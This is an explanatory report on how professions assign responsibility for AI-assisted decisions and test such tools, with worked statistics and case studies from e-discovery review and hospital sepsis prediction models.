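# How medicine, law, aircraft maintenance and accounting decide when to rely on an AI tool

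## Who answers for the result, and what relying on a tool means

A decision aid is a tool whose output a professional considers before deciding. For example, radiologists use software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. Lawyers use search and drafting tools, many of which now run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Airlines use sensors and software to check for wear in an engine or gearbox, and auditors use programs that flag unusual entries in a company's ledger. An autonomous system's output, by contrast, takes effect without a person reviewing each case.

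Medicine, law, aircraft maintenance and auditing had rules about responsibility long before AI tools existed, and those rules mostly still apply. A named person or firm answers for the result, whatever tool helped produce it. People who can lose a licence over a tool's mistake have good reason to ask how often the tool is wrong. They usually adopt a new tool in stages, and evidence that is enough for one stage may not be enough for the next.

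### Signatures, lawsuits and licences

The treating clinician answers for a patient's diagnosis and treatment. The patient can sue the clinician, and often the hospital, for malpractice. In the United States, state medical boards grant and can revoke physicians' licences. *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents those boards, keeps this arrangement for AI. The boards regulate physicians rather than tools, and the physician is "ultimately responsible" for using AI and accountable for any harm. A physician who follows a tool's recommendation without a rationale may fall short of the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who overrides the tool should write down why.

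Some physicians dislike this. In remarks reported by Law360, Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, complained that the federation wanted the physician to be "solely liable". The guidance's word is "ultimately", which is weaker. Ehrenfeld thought responsibility should go to whoever is best placed to reduce the risk. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) raises a related objection, that clinicians stay liable while AI health companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. Responsibility is even harder to assign when no physician looks at the case. In May, the Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) announced a workgroup to study AI that works with little or no direct supervision, including agents, which are systems that carry out several steps towards a goal.

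In litigation, the lawyer of record signs each court filing. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into what the filing asserts. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), New York lawyers had filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The court punished them under Rule 11, as National Law Review's *New ABA Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* notes, and needed no new law to do so. Clients can also sue for malpractice, and the state supreme courts and bar authorities that admit lawyers can suspend or disbar them.

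Courts and tribunals have recently suspended or banned several lawyers over AI-generated errors. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland attorney who had been dishonest about citing four invented cases and had committed other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney*, Mullane (2026), writing for the US Board of Immigration Appeals, imposed the same six-month suspension as a federal appeals court had. Sethi's brief contained material invented by AI, and he had made false statements about using AI. He had argued that disclosure or verification requirements would deal with the risk. Dino (2026), in *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*, reports a ban for repeated failure to verify AI-assisted submissions. All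 three lawyers had failed to check the AI's output, and the two American lawyers had also been untruthful about what they had done, but none was sanctioned merely for using AI.

Of the four fields, aircraft maintenance ties responsibility most directly to a signature. Under Part 43 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the person who approves a finished job enters their signature and certificate number in the maintenance record. That signature approves the aircraft for return to service, but "only for the work performed". The rule on persons authorized to approve aircraft for return to service allows certificated mechanics, repair stations and a few others to give this approval. eCFR's *Approval for return to service after maintenance, preventive maintenance, rebuilding, or alteration* prohibits anyone from giving it without the record entry. The Federal Aviation Administration issues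 the certificates and can revoke them. The operator, often an airline, has a separate and wider duty to keep the aircraft airworthy, which a mechanic's signature for one repair does not fulfill. After an accident, either the mechanic or the operator may be sued.

The partner and the firm both answer for an audit. Under the UK's *Companies Act 2006*, the auditor must state whether the accounts give a "true and fair view" and must carry out the investigations needed to form an opinion on the company's records. *Audit related provisions*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), one of the bodies that register audit firms, explains that when the auditor is a firm, a "senior statutory auditor", normally a partner, signs in their own name on the firm's behalf. The Act's section headed *Senior statutory auditor* provides that signing does not add to the partner's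 civil liability. A lawsuit over a bad audit is therefore mainly a risk to the firm, but the partner can still lose the right to sign audits. Government guidance on the Act also covers criminal offences in connection with auditors' reports. In the United States, state boards of accountancy license the accountants, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board registers firms that audit listed companies. Large firms therefore run their own certification process for audit tools before their staff may use them.

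### Three degrees of reliance

Two professionals can use the same program and rely on it to very different extents. A professional may treat the output as advice, include it in the result after an independent check, or base the decision on it alone. An independent check is a way of catching the tool's errors that does not depend on the tool.

One example of advice is a program that suggests an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, for a clinician to consider. The example comes from *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The full text is transcribed in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements against such a program, provided the clinician can review the basis for the recommendation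 and need not rely primarily on it. But the program stays under FDA oversight if it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. A program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours also stays under oversight, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a prediction in an emergency. One that predicts "future" events in general would not.

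For checked use, the FDA offers a factory. In a January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug development, the agency imagines a manufacturer whose AI system examines images of every vial of an injectable drug to see whether it holds the right volume. Staff also measure the volume directly in a representative sample from each batch. The draft rates "model risk" by combining two things: how much the model contributes to the decision compared with other evidence, and how bad a wrong decision would be. A wrong volume can lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. The sample measurements make the model's influence low, and the overall risk comes out as medium. (The check has limits. Sampling should expose a model that misreads a whole batch, but one badly filled vial could slip past both.)

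In the draft's other example, a drug under development can cause a life-threatening reaction, and earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours after dosing. The sponsor now wants to use a model alone to choose which participants may go home. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high. For a high-risk model, the FDA wants stricter performance criteria and may ask for much more documentation.

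Medical device regulators in several countries use a similar scale. The table in FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* has four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest). For a patient in a critical condition, software that informs care falls in category II, software that drives care in III, and software that treats or diagnoses in IV. For a non-serious condition, software that informs or drives care falls in category I, and software that treats or diagnoses in II.

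The demands on a tool should rise when no one reviews its results. Suppose a tool is wrong in 1 case in 100, and a reviewer misses 1 in 10 of its errors. A wrong result then gets through in 1 case in 1,000. Without the reviewer, the tool itself must be wrong in no more than 1 case in 1,000 to keep the outcome as safe. Its error rate must be ten times lower, and proving that takes about ten times as many test cases.

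The least dependable figure in this calculation is the share of the tool's errors that the reviewer misses, 1 in 10. Automation bias is the tendency of people who rely on a tool to accept its wrong output or miss what it fails to flag. The FDA's guidance calls these errors of commission and omission, and warns that urgency makes the bias worse. If automation bias leads the reviewer to miss half the tool's errors, five times as many wrong results get through, although the tool has not changed. Deskilling, in which people who regularly use a tool lose the ability to do the task without it, could have the same effect more slowly. The Federation of State Medical Boards lists "skill degradation" among the harms of over-reliance. Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem, giving a tool's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. An averse reviewer lets few of the tool's errors through but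 also loses much of its benefit.

How much a person relies on a tool therefore depends on how they use it, not just on how it is labeled. A legal research tool sold as an aid becomes the only basis for a citation as soon as the lawyer stops looking the cases up. This is also why, in its draft, the FDA asks developers to test the person and the model together when a person stays involved.

### Why "90% accurate" can mean mostly false alarms

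Suppose a tool screens 10,000 patients for a disease that 1% of them have. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the disease that it does not flag, is also 90%.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Well | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

The tool raises an alert for 90 of the 100 ill patients and for 990 of the 9,900 who are well. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, is therefore 90 out of 1,080, or about 8%.

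In general, where p is the share of people who are ill:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The result depends heavily on p, the share of patients who are ill. In a clinic where 10% of patients are ill, the same tool gives 900 true alerts and 900 false ones, and its positive predictive value rises to 50%. A hospital that reads only the sensitivity and specificity on a vendor's sheet cannot tell what share of the alerts will be correct. Overall accuracy is even less useful, because where 1% of patients are ill, a program that never raised an alert would be right about 99% of them and would miss every patient who was ill.

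Whether 8% is acceptable depends on how much doctors rely on the tool. If an alert only prompts a doctor to take a second look, doctors make 990 unnecessary checks and may start to ignore the alerts. If the alert alone triggers treatment, 990 healthy people get treatment they do not need. The 10 missed patients are a problem either way, and a worse one if nobody else checks the patients the tool doesn't flag. Lawyers who search large document collections use the same two measures, but call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".

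### What a clean record proves

Professionals often judge a tool by their own experience of it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, gives this practice some official support. It states that a tool designed for legal work "may require less independent verification or review", particularly where the lawyer's experience with it gives reasonable grounds for relying on its results. The Mississippi Bar adopted the same wording. An article in the National Law Review calls the guidance simply wrong, and gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who has used a research tool before and believes it performs well.

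How much should that lawyer's experience count? Suppose the tool fails at an unknown rate p, and n independent cases have produced no failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 40 searches without a false citation, the lawyer can rule out failure rates above about 7.5%, which is little reassurance for someone who files several citations a week. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 clean searches, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but the lawyer can't tell that from the clean record alone.

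Even this is generous, because the rule assumes that the cases are independent, that they resemble future cases, and that someone would have noticed a failure.

Three hundred invoices from one supplier, all on the same template, may give an auditor little more evidence than one invoice would. Cases also stop being representative when the work changes. A clean record on common questions of contract law does not show how well a tool handles obscure points of immigration law. A hospital's patients or a vendor's software can also change from one year to the next. The FDA's draft calls it data drift when the data a model receives in use differ from the data used to build it.

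Unseen failures are probably the most serious of the three problems, because relying on a tool tends to make its failures harder to notice. A lawyer who does not look up the citations will not find the false one, and a clinic may never hear about a patient it wrongly sent home. If people notice only a share d of failures, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). With one failure in five noticed, 300 apparently clean cases rule out only failure rates above 5%, rather than above 1%. The critic of the bar association therefore has the stronger argument that a good record justifies less checking only if somebody was checking while the record built up.

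### The usual order of evidence

A deployment gate is a condition that a system must be shown to meet before it gets more scope or less review. The possible kinds of evidence tend to come in a rough order, starting with the cheap and harmless ones. Developers and buyers first test the tool on past cases, where they already have the answers and a mistake hurts nobody. External validation is a harder version of this test, using data from places or times other than those the tool was built on. In a silent trial, the tool then runs on live cases while its output stays hidden from the people making the decisions. Live use follows, often as a pilot limited to chosen sites, users or cases, and in medicine sometimes as a randomised trial.

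Once a tool is in regular use, service experience builds up. In aviation, that experience can help a monitoring system gain or keep maintenance credit, which is official permission for it to replace or change a maintenance task. This is also when regulators tend to review how firms choose and supervise their tools. Researchers can run experiments on automation bias and algorithm aversion at almost any time, since they need only willing professionals and prepared cases. Before-and-after studies of deskilling are possible only after people have worked with a tool for some time. Surveys and failure reports come last, when enough people are using the tool for the rarer mistakes to turn up.

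## Tests on past cases: machine review of documents in litigation

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over documents on a given subject. The side that receives the request searches its emails, files and messages for relevant documents, withholds any that lawyer-client privilege protects, and produces the rest. The work is expensive. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which about 322,500 documents cost almost $792,000 to process from start to finish, and a 2012 RAND survey in which reading and sorting documents made up 73% of the average cost of production.

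Lawyers long limited how much they had to read by running keyword searches and reading only the matches, and they tended to overestimate how many of the relevant documents they had found. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched the files of a case about a train accident. They searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%. To measure how well a search worked, someone has to check it against documents whose relevance a person has judged separately.

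### How the software learns from lawyers' decisions

Lawyers call the newer method predictive coding or technology-assisted review. It relies on a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. The early products, as Ahmadia and colleagues describe them, work roughly like this:

1. Lawyers read a random sample of the collection and mark each document relevant or irrelevant. This "control set" is for testing, and the software never trains on it.
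2. They mark a second group of documents, the training set, and feed those decisions to the software.
3. The software breaks each document into features, such as words and phrases, and works out how strongly each feature points towards relevance.
4. It scores every document in the collection. The lawyers compare its predictions for the control set with their own markings. If the match is poor, they mark more documents and train it again.
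5. When further training stops helping, they choose a cut-off score. They usually read the documents above it before producing them, and leave the rest unread apart from a sample.

One common classifier, logistic regression, turns the features into a probability:

probability of relevance = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is 1 if the document contains a given feature and 0 if it does not. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. If the request concerns destroyed evidence, the word "shredding" will probably get a large positive weight. Lowering the cut-off raises recall, the share of relevant documents that the search finds. But it usually lowers precision, the share of selected documents that are relevant.

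A newer variant, Continuous Active Learning, has no separate training stage. Lawyers read the highest-scoring documents first, and the software relearns from their decisions. The lawyers stop when the top of the list contains almost nothing relevant or new. Grossman and Cormack, who own the trademark on the variant's name, recommend it when lawyers will read every document before producing it.

### The 2009 test

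The evidence that most persuaded courts came from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly research exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2009 its organisers gave eleven teams 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company, along with an invented legal complaint and seven requests for documents. For each request, a senior lawyer called the topic authority told the teams what counted as relevant.

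No answer key existed, so the organisers built one. Law students or professional reviewers marked a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. The teams could appeal against any marking they disagreed with. The topic authority ruled on the appeals, and the final markings became the key.

In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) used the same key to grade the human reviewers too. They used the reviewers' first markings to estimate how the reviewers would have done on the whole collection, then compared those estimates with the results of two of the teams. H5, a legal search company, handled one request by writing large numbers of narrow search rules. The University of Waterloo, where Cormack ran the work, handled four with a classifier first developed to filter spam. Both teams also read between 0.5% and 4.1%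 of the collection themselves for each request.

| Request (manual reviewers) | Assisted recall | Assisted precision | Manual recall | Manual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions (students) | 77.8% | 91.2% | 75.6% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting rule (students) | 67.3% | 88.4% | 79.9% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts (professionals) | 86.5% | 69.2% | 25.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents (professionals) | 76.2% | 84.4% | 36.9% | 25.5% |
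| Football and gambling (professionals) | 76.1% | 90.7% | 79.0% | 89.0% |
| Average | 76.7% | 84.7% | 59.3% | 31.7% |

The difference in average precision is far too large to be due to chance. The difference in average recall is not statistically significant. The manual reviewers had higher recall on two requests, but those differences were not significant either.

The low precision, 5%, mostly reflects how few relevant documents there were, as in screening for a rare disease. The published figures imply that only about 2,500 of the 836,165 documents concerned prepay transactions, so wrongly picking a little over 4% of the rest would be enough to make precision that low.

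Grossman and Cormack looked at 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed in the requests about football and document destruction. They judged that 65% were plain mistakes, 31% came from misreading the guidelines and only 4% were debatable. One reviewer marked an email irrelevant to document destruction although its writer promised to be "shredding 'till 11am".

### Was it a fair contest?

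In *Humans Against the Machines* (2020), Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues think courts and vendors have greatly exaggerated the importance of this result. The four, two lawyers and two consultants, use predictive coding in almost all their own cases.

They point out that Grossman and Cormack chose the two teams most likely to win. Average recall across all 24 entries from the eleven teams was 41.4%, well below the manual reviewers' 59.3%. This comparison is inexact because the teams' average covers all seven requests, including one whose answer key the organisers considered unreliable, while the manual average covers five. Grossman and Cormack had admitted the selection and corrected for it statistically, and the differences in precision held up. But the correction only deals with the possibility that two teams out of eleven got lucky. It doesn't show how a typical product performs, which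 is what a law firm choosing one wants to know.

The label "machine" is also misleading. People on the Waterloo team read every document they submitted and removed the software's mistakes, so their review accounts for some of the high precision.

Professionals handled three of the five requests, and on two of those their recall was far worse than the students'. This weakens another objection, that volunteer law students are a poor stand-in for practising lawyers. Professional reviewers also made the plain mistakes described above, which Keeling and colleagues cite as evidence about students. Their stronger objection is that the manual review lacked the supervision and second checks of a well-run project.

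The appeals are the most serious problem. Only the software teams could appeal, and the topic authority knew whom a ruling would favour. Teams won about 90% of their appeals on average, which could mean either that the reviewers were wrong that often or that the authorities leaned towards the teams they had been advising. Scaling up from the sample magnified any bias, because a document that no team had selected could count up to 150 times as much as another. The information scientist William Webber, whom Keeling and colleagues cite, found that the students' precision on one request rises from 5% to 41% without the scaling.

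The results support the fairly narrow conclusion that two skilled teams, combining software with their own reading, did at least as well as a single pass by human reviewers while reading about 2% of the documents. This undermines the idea that having a person read everything is the safe option, but it is not evidence that other products work. Grossman and Cormack wrote in 2020 that most of the methods at TREC had done worse than manual review, and that vendors had relabelled existing products and cited the pair's 2011 article as proof that the products worked.

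Keeling and colleagues also ran two experiments on a real case with more than 10 million documents. In the first, they set the software's cut-off to give 75% recall, and its precision was about 81%. Lawyers then read the selected documents and removed those they thought irrelevant. In a sample of 1,602, they removed 218. Experts rechecked those 218 and agreed that 161 were irrelevant, but judged the other 57 relevant.

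Keeling and colleagues report a final precision of 96.4%, which seems to be a mistake. The figure is the share of the sample left after subtracting the 57 relevant documents that the lawyers wrongly removed, but such errors lower recall, not precision. If 19% of the sample was irrelevant, as the software's precision implies, there were about 309 irrelevant documents, and the lawyers removed only 161 of them. About 148 would remain among the 1,384 documents they kept, for a precision of about 89%. The lawyers therefore improved on the software's precision by about half as much as reported.

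The second experiment tested whether the software could pick out the most important documents. Of 1,015 documents that lawyers later used as exhibits, 42% scored below 90 out of 100. Keeling and colleagues conclude that the software cannot reliably find key evidence. But the score measures how closely a document resembles other relevant ones, and nobody had trained the software to recognise importance. The article also does not report how many exhibits scored below the cut-off, which would show whether the software had missed them.

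### Sampling the discard pile

Lawyers can test a search on their current case without already knowing which documents in the whole collection are relevant. They do this by reading a random sample of the documents the software left out.

Suppose software selects 100,000 documents from a collection of 1,000,000, and 80,000 of those selected are relevant, so precision is 80%. The lawyers draw a random sample of 2,000 from the 900,000 discarded documents and find 20 relevant ones, or 1%. If the same share of all the discarded documents is relevant, the software missed about 9,000 relevant documents.

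recall = found / (found + missed) = 80,000 / (80,000 + 9,000) ≈ 90%

Another sample of 2,000 might have contained 15 relevant documents, or 27. The standard error of the 1% is

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0022

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.56% to 1.44%. The discard pile then holds between about 5,100 and 12,900 relevant documents, and recall is between about 86% and 94%. With so few relevant documents in the sample, Grossman and Cormack advise using the binomial distribution instead, which gives about 85% to 94%.

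Recall is the share of relevant documents that the software finds, so it can be far below 99% even when only 1% of the discarded documents are relevant, especially if relevant documents are rare. Ahmadia and colleagues give the example of 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them relevant. The software discards 491,500, and a sample of 1,500 from that pile contains 10 relevant ones, a rate of 0.67%. Estimated recall is 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. A sample like this would reveal a disastrous search but is too imprecise to distinguish a mediocre one from a good one.

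Lawyers also read the documents that the software selects and miss some of the relevant ones, which the calculation ignores. If they recognise 85% of the 80,000, they produce 68,000, and recall for the whole process falls to 76%. Grossman and Cormack therefore suggest sampling three piles: 400 documents that the lawyers plan to produce, 400 that they read and rejected, and 1,600 that the software left out. They suggest shuffling the samples together so that the person checking them cannot tell which pile a document came from.

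### What the courts asked for

The federal court in Manhattan appears to have been the first US court to approve predictive coding, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a sex-discrimination suit against an advertising group. The case involved more than three million emails. The defendant proposed to train its software in seven rounds and then review only the 40,000 highest-scoring emails. Judge Andrew Peck allowed the software and accepted seven rounds, provided that more could follow if needed. He would not fix the 40,000 limit in advance because he wanted to see the trained software's results, with quality checks, before deciding where the review could stop. He allowed the software partly because he considered computer-assisted review better than the alternatives, and he relied heavily on the 2011 article for that view.

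Accounts differ on whether the defendant had to show the plaintiffs its training documents, including the irrelevant ones. Keeling and colleagues write that the court required it to. Peck, the judge in the case, wrote in his 2015 opinion in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* that the defendant had volunteered them. He added that courts were split on whether they could order such disclosure when the parties did not agree to it.

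By then, Peck wrote, it was "black letter law" that courts would let a party use such software if it wanted to. Rio Tinto and Vale, two mining companies, had negotiated a detailed protocol, which he approved but did not impose. Before starting, each side had to name its software, the person in charge and the documents it would search. If it first narrowed the collection with keywords, it had to sample what the keywords excluded. It had to hand over every non-privileged document used for training or the control set, relevant or not. People had to read any documents the software could not process. Before producing documents, each side had to sample those its software had rejected and disclose the size of the sample, the number of relevant documents in it and the estimated recall.

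The protocol set no minimum recall. It required samples large enough for a margin of error of 2 percentage points, but this guarantees little. In the example above, 2% of the discard pile is 18,000 documents, twice the number that the software probably missed.

There is no minimum because the legal duty is to make a reasonable search in proportion to what is at stake. Peck thought it wrong to hold software to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review, because parties would then avoid the software for fear of lengthy disputes. The US Tax Court had similarly let a party use predictive coding in 2014, and said the opponent could ask for more if it could show that the result was incomplete.

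A fixed figure would also be less objective than it looks, because recall depends on who wrote the answer key. In an earlier study that Grossman and Cormack re-examined, one team of human reviewers had 77% recall against a key that a senior lawyer had settled, but 49% against the documents the company had originally produced. Recall can also be high when most of the documents produced are irrelevant. In a 2018 airline case that Grossman and Cormack mention, one defendant achieved 97% recall, but only about 600,000 of the 3.5 million documents it handed over were relevant.

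Courts have kept to this approach. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2024 order in litigation against Uber, in which the court required the company to disclose its recall but declined to specify a percentage. They call it a misconception that a review is complete once recall reaches 75% or 80%, and advise the parties to agree before the review begins on what to measure and when to stop.

### Review by large language models

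The newest products replace the trained classifier with a large language model. A lawyer writes a prompt describing what is relevant, rather than marking thousands of examples, and the model applies it to each document and gives a reason. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a testing method that is deliberately close to the older one. (Three of the five work for Relativity, which sells document-review software.) Lawyers refine the prompt on a small, varied group of documents, then test it on a fresh random sample of about 1,000 before they pay to run it on everything. The person writing the prompt should not see the test documents. After the review, the lawyers sample the whole collection again.

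A sample of 1,000 documents may contain too few relevant ones to estimate recall precisely. If 10% of the collection is relevant, the sample contains about 100 relevant documents, and an estimated recall of 90% is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. If only 2% is relevant, the sample contains about 20, and the uncertainty grows to about 13 points.

If a vendor updates a language model in the middle of a case, the lawyers are no longer using the system that was tested. Ahmadia and colleagues say that a new model, a changed prompt or a substantially different set of documents may each call for a new test. They also warn that the model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer, and may make reviewers trust it too much.

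One of the article's suggestions carries a similar risk. It proposes that the people checking the sample first judge each document without knowing the model's answer, then review the disagreements and change their judgments where they see fit. This will catch some of the checkers' mistakes, but it also lets the model's answers influence the key that the lawyers use to grade it. The article recommends logging every change, and it would be sensible to report recall before and after the changes.

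The published results look good but come from people with a stake in them. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2024 Relativity study in which the company's model had 96% recall and human reviewers about 55%. They also cite Tara Emory's 2025 case study of the company's product. Emory found that it did well on questions of meaning but less well when relevance depended on a date or on several conditions at once, such as naming a certain company and discussing a certain topic.

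### Testing a legal research tool

Legal research tools need a different test because they have no fixed set of documents to sample. A tool can cite a case that does not exist, which is the error behind the recent court sanctions. It can also cite a real case for a point it does not support, or leave out the authority that decides the question.

To test for all three, lawyers would run questions they have already researched through the tool and look up every citation. Checking that a case exists takes a minute, but deciding whether it supports the point takes judgement, so two lawyers should grade that independently, as with relevance. The test also has to count omissions and refusals, because otherwise a tool that answered only easy questions would get the best score.

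A tool's error rate depends on whether testers count citations or answers. If 1 citation in 100 is wrong and each answer contains five, about 5% of answers contain at least one error (1 − 0.99⁵). A vendor that advertises 99% accurate citations and a critic who finds errors in one answer out of 20 could therefore be describing the same tool. Old test questions can also become unreliable, because a later ruling may have made the expected answer wrong or the model may have seen the question and its answer in training.

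### New cases and new users

Even a careful test on past cases gives only a forecast of how a tool will perform on the next one. In the 2009 exercise, one team's recall was about 20% on the requests about prepay transactions and document destruction but 77% on the one about football, though all three concerned the same company's emails. A buyer who had seen only the football result would have greatly overestimated the tool's recall on the other two.

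Testing software on many past cases helps lawyers decide whether to rely on it. Grossman and Cormack describe a 2016 TREC exercise that simulated 34 separate reviews, using emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida. Six professional reviewers spent six weeks preparing the answer key. As of 2020, very few commercial products had been through a similar test. Even without one, before lawyers send anything to the other side, they can test document review software on the new case by checking a sample of the documents it discarded. A lawyer with a new research question has no such sample and has to look up the citations the tool gives.

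Past cases also provide little evidence of how people will behave once they have the tool. The manual reviewers of 2009 worked without software, so their mistakes do not show what a lawyer does after seeing that a program has scored a document 5 out of 100. In Keeling and colleagues' first experiment, the lawyers worked from the software's selection and seem to have let through nearly half of the irrelevant documents in it. They may have trusted the software too much or been tired. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because no second group read the same documents without knowing the software had picked them.

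## Silent trials: checking a tool on local patients before anyone acts on it

Hospitals often buy prediction software that its developer has tested only on patients elsewhere. A well-known example of what can go wrong is a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, which supplies electronic medical records to many US hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Patients are more likely to survive if treated early, so a few hours' warning could save lives. Epic built the model on data from three health care organisations and released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a risk score between 0 and 100 from each patient's record. Staff get an alert when the score reaches the hospital's chosen cut-off.

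Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. With a cut-off of 6, the model caught 843 of these cases and missed 1,709, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and about 88% of those stays did not involve sepsis.

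In 660 of those 843 cases, the patient got antibiotics promptly, so an alert had little to add. The tool raised about 38 alerts for each of the other 183 cases, where an alert might have helped.

The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported much better results, partly because it defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the study accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but considered its definition, which relied on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

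### What Epic changed

The original model's inputs also included orders for antibiotics, which doctors often give because they already suspect sepsis. Its scores could therefore partly reflect the suspicions of the doctors it was supposed to warn. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using data from 77,582 Michigan hospital stays. When they counted every score up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. When they also left out scores from after the first sign that doctors were testing for or treating sepsis, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

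Epic released a second version in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reports that the company began work on it in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study came out. Epic adopted an international consensus definition called Sepsis-3, which requires both a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. It also replaced the simple regression model with a large set of decision trees, which each hospital can train on its own past patients.

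Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. All four had trained it locally and were already using it for alerts. The old version kept running with its scores hidden, which let the researchers compare the two on the same patients. The new version did better at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, but the results varied a lot between sites.

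| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that are right at that cut-off | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The last row matters because Epic advises hospitals to disregard first-hour scores unless a blood count is available. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases (60% of the remaining 70%) and about 54% of Emory's.

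By Epic's own count, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

### Why results differ between hospitals

Sepsis is harder to predict at some hospitals because of the patients they treat. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the model's old version, covering more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because very sick patients resemble septic ones. The new version has the same weakness. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US.

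Hospitals also differ in how they record a diagnosis. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 visits and got 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. The model's scores were identical each time, but its AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. A vendor and a hospital that use different definitions may therefore disagree about a tool's accuracy even if neither has made a mistake.

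Hospitals also differ in how soon data becomes available. If a hospital is slow to draw or process blood, the model has fewer results to use in the first hour. Equipment matters too. A hospital in Toronto found that a change as small as an image's file format can ruin a model's predictions.

For these reasons, a cut-off that works in one place may not work in another. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of the sepsis cases in the table if it had used Emory's cut-off of 37, and Emory's staff would have had many more false alerts with Michigan's cut-off of 14.

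### One outside test or repeated local ones

*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that a good result on outside data does not show that a tool is safe or useful. Researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the places that will use the tool. Many models also rely on inputs that reflect how a hospital operates, so Youssef and colleagues would want an explanation if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They propose that each hospital test a tool on its own patients before using it, and repeat the test regularly because patients and working practices change.

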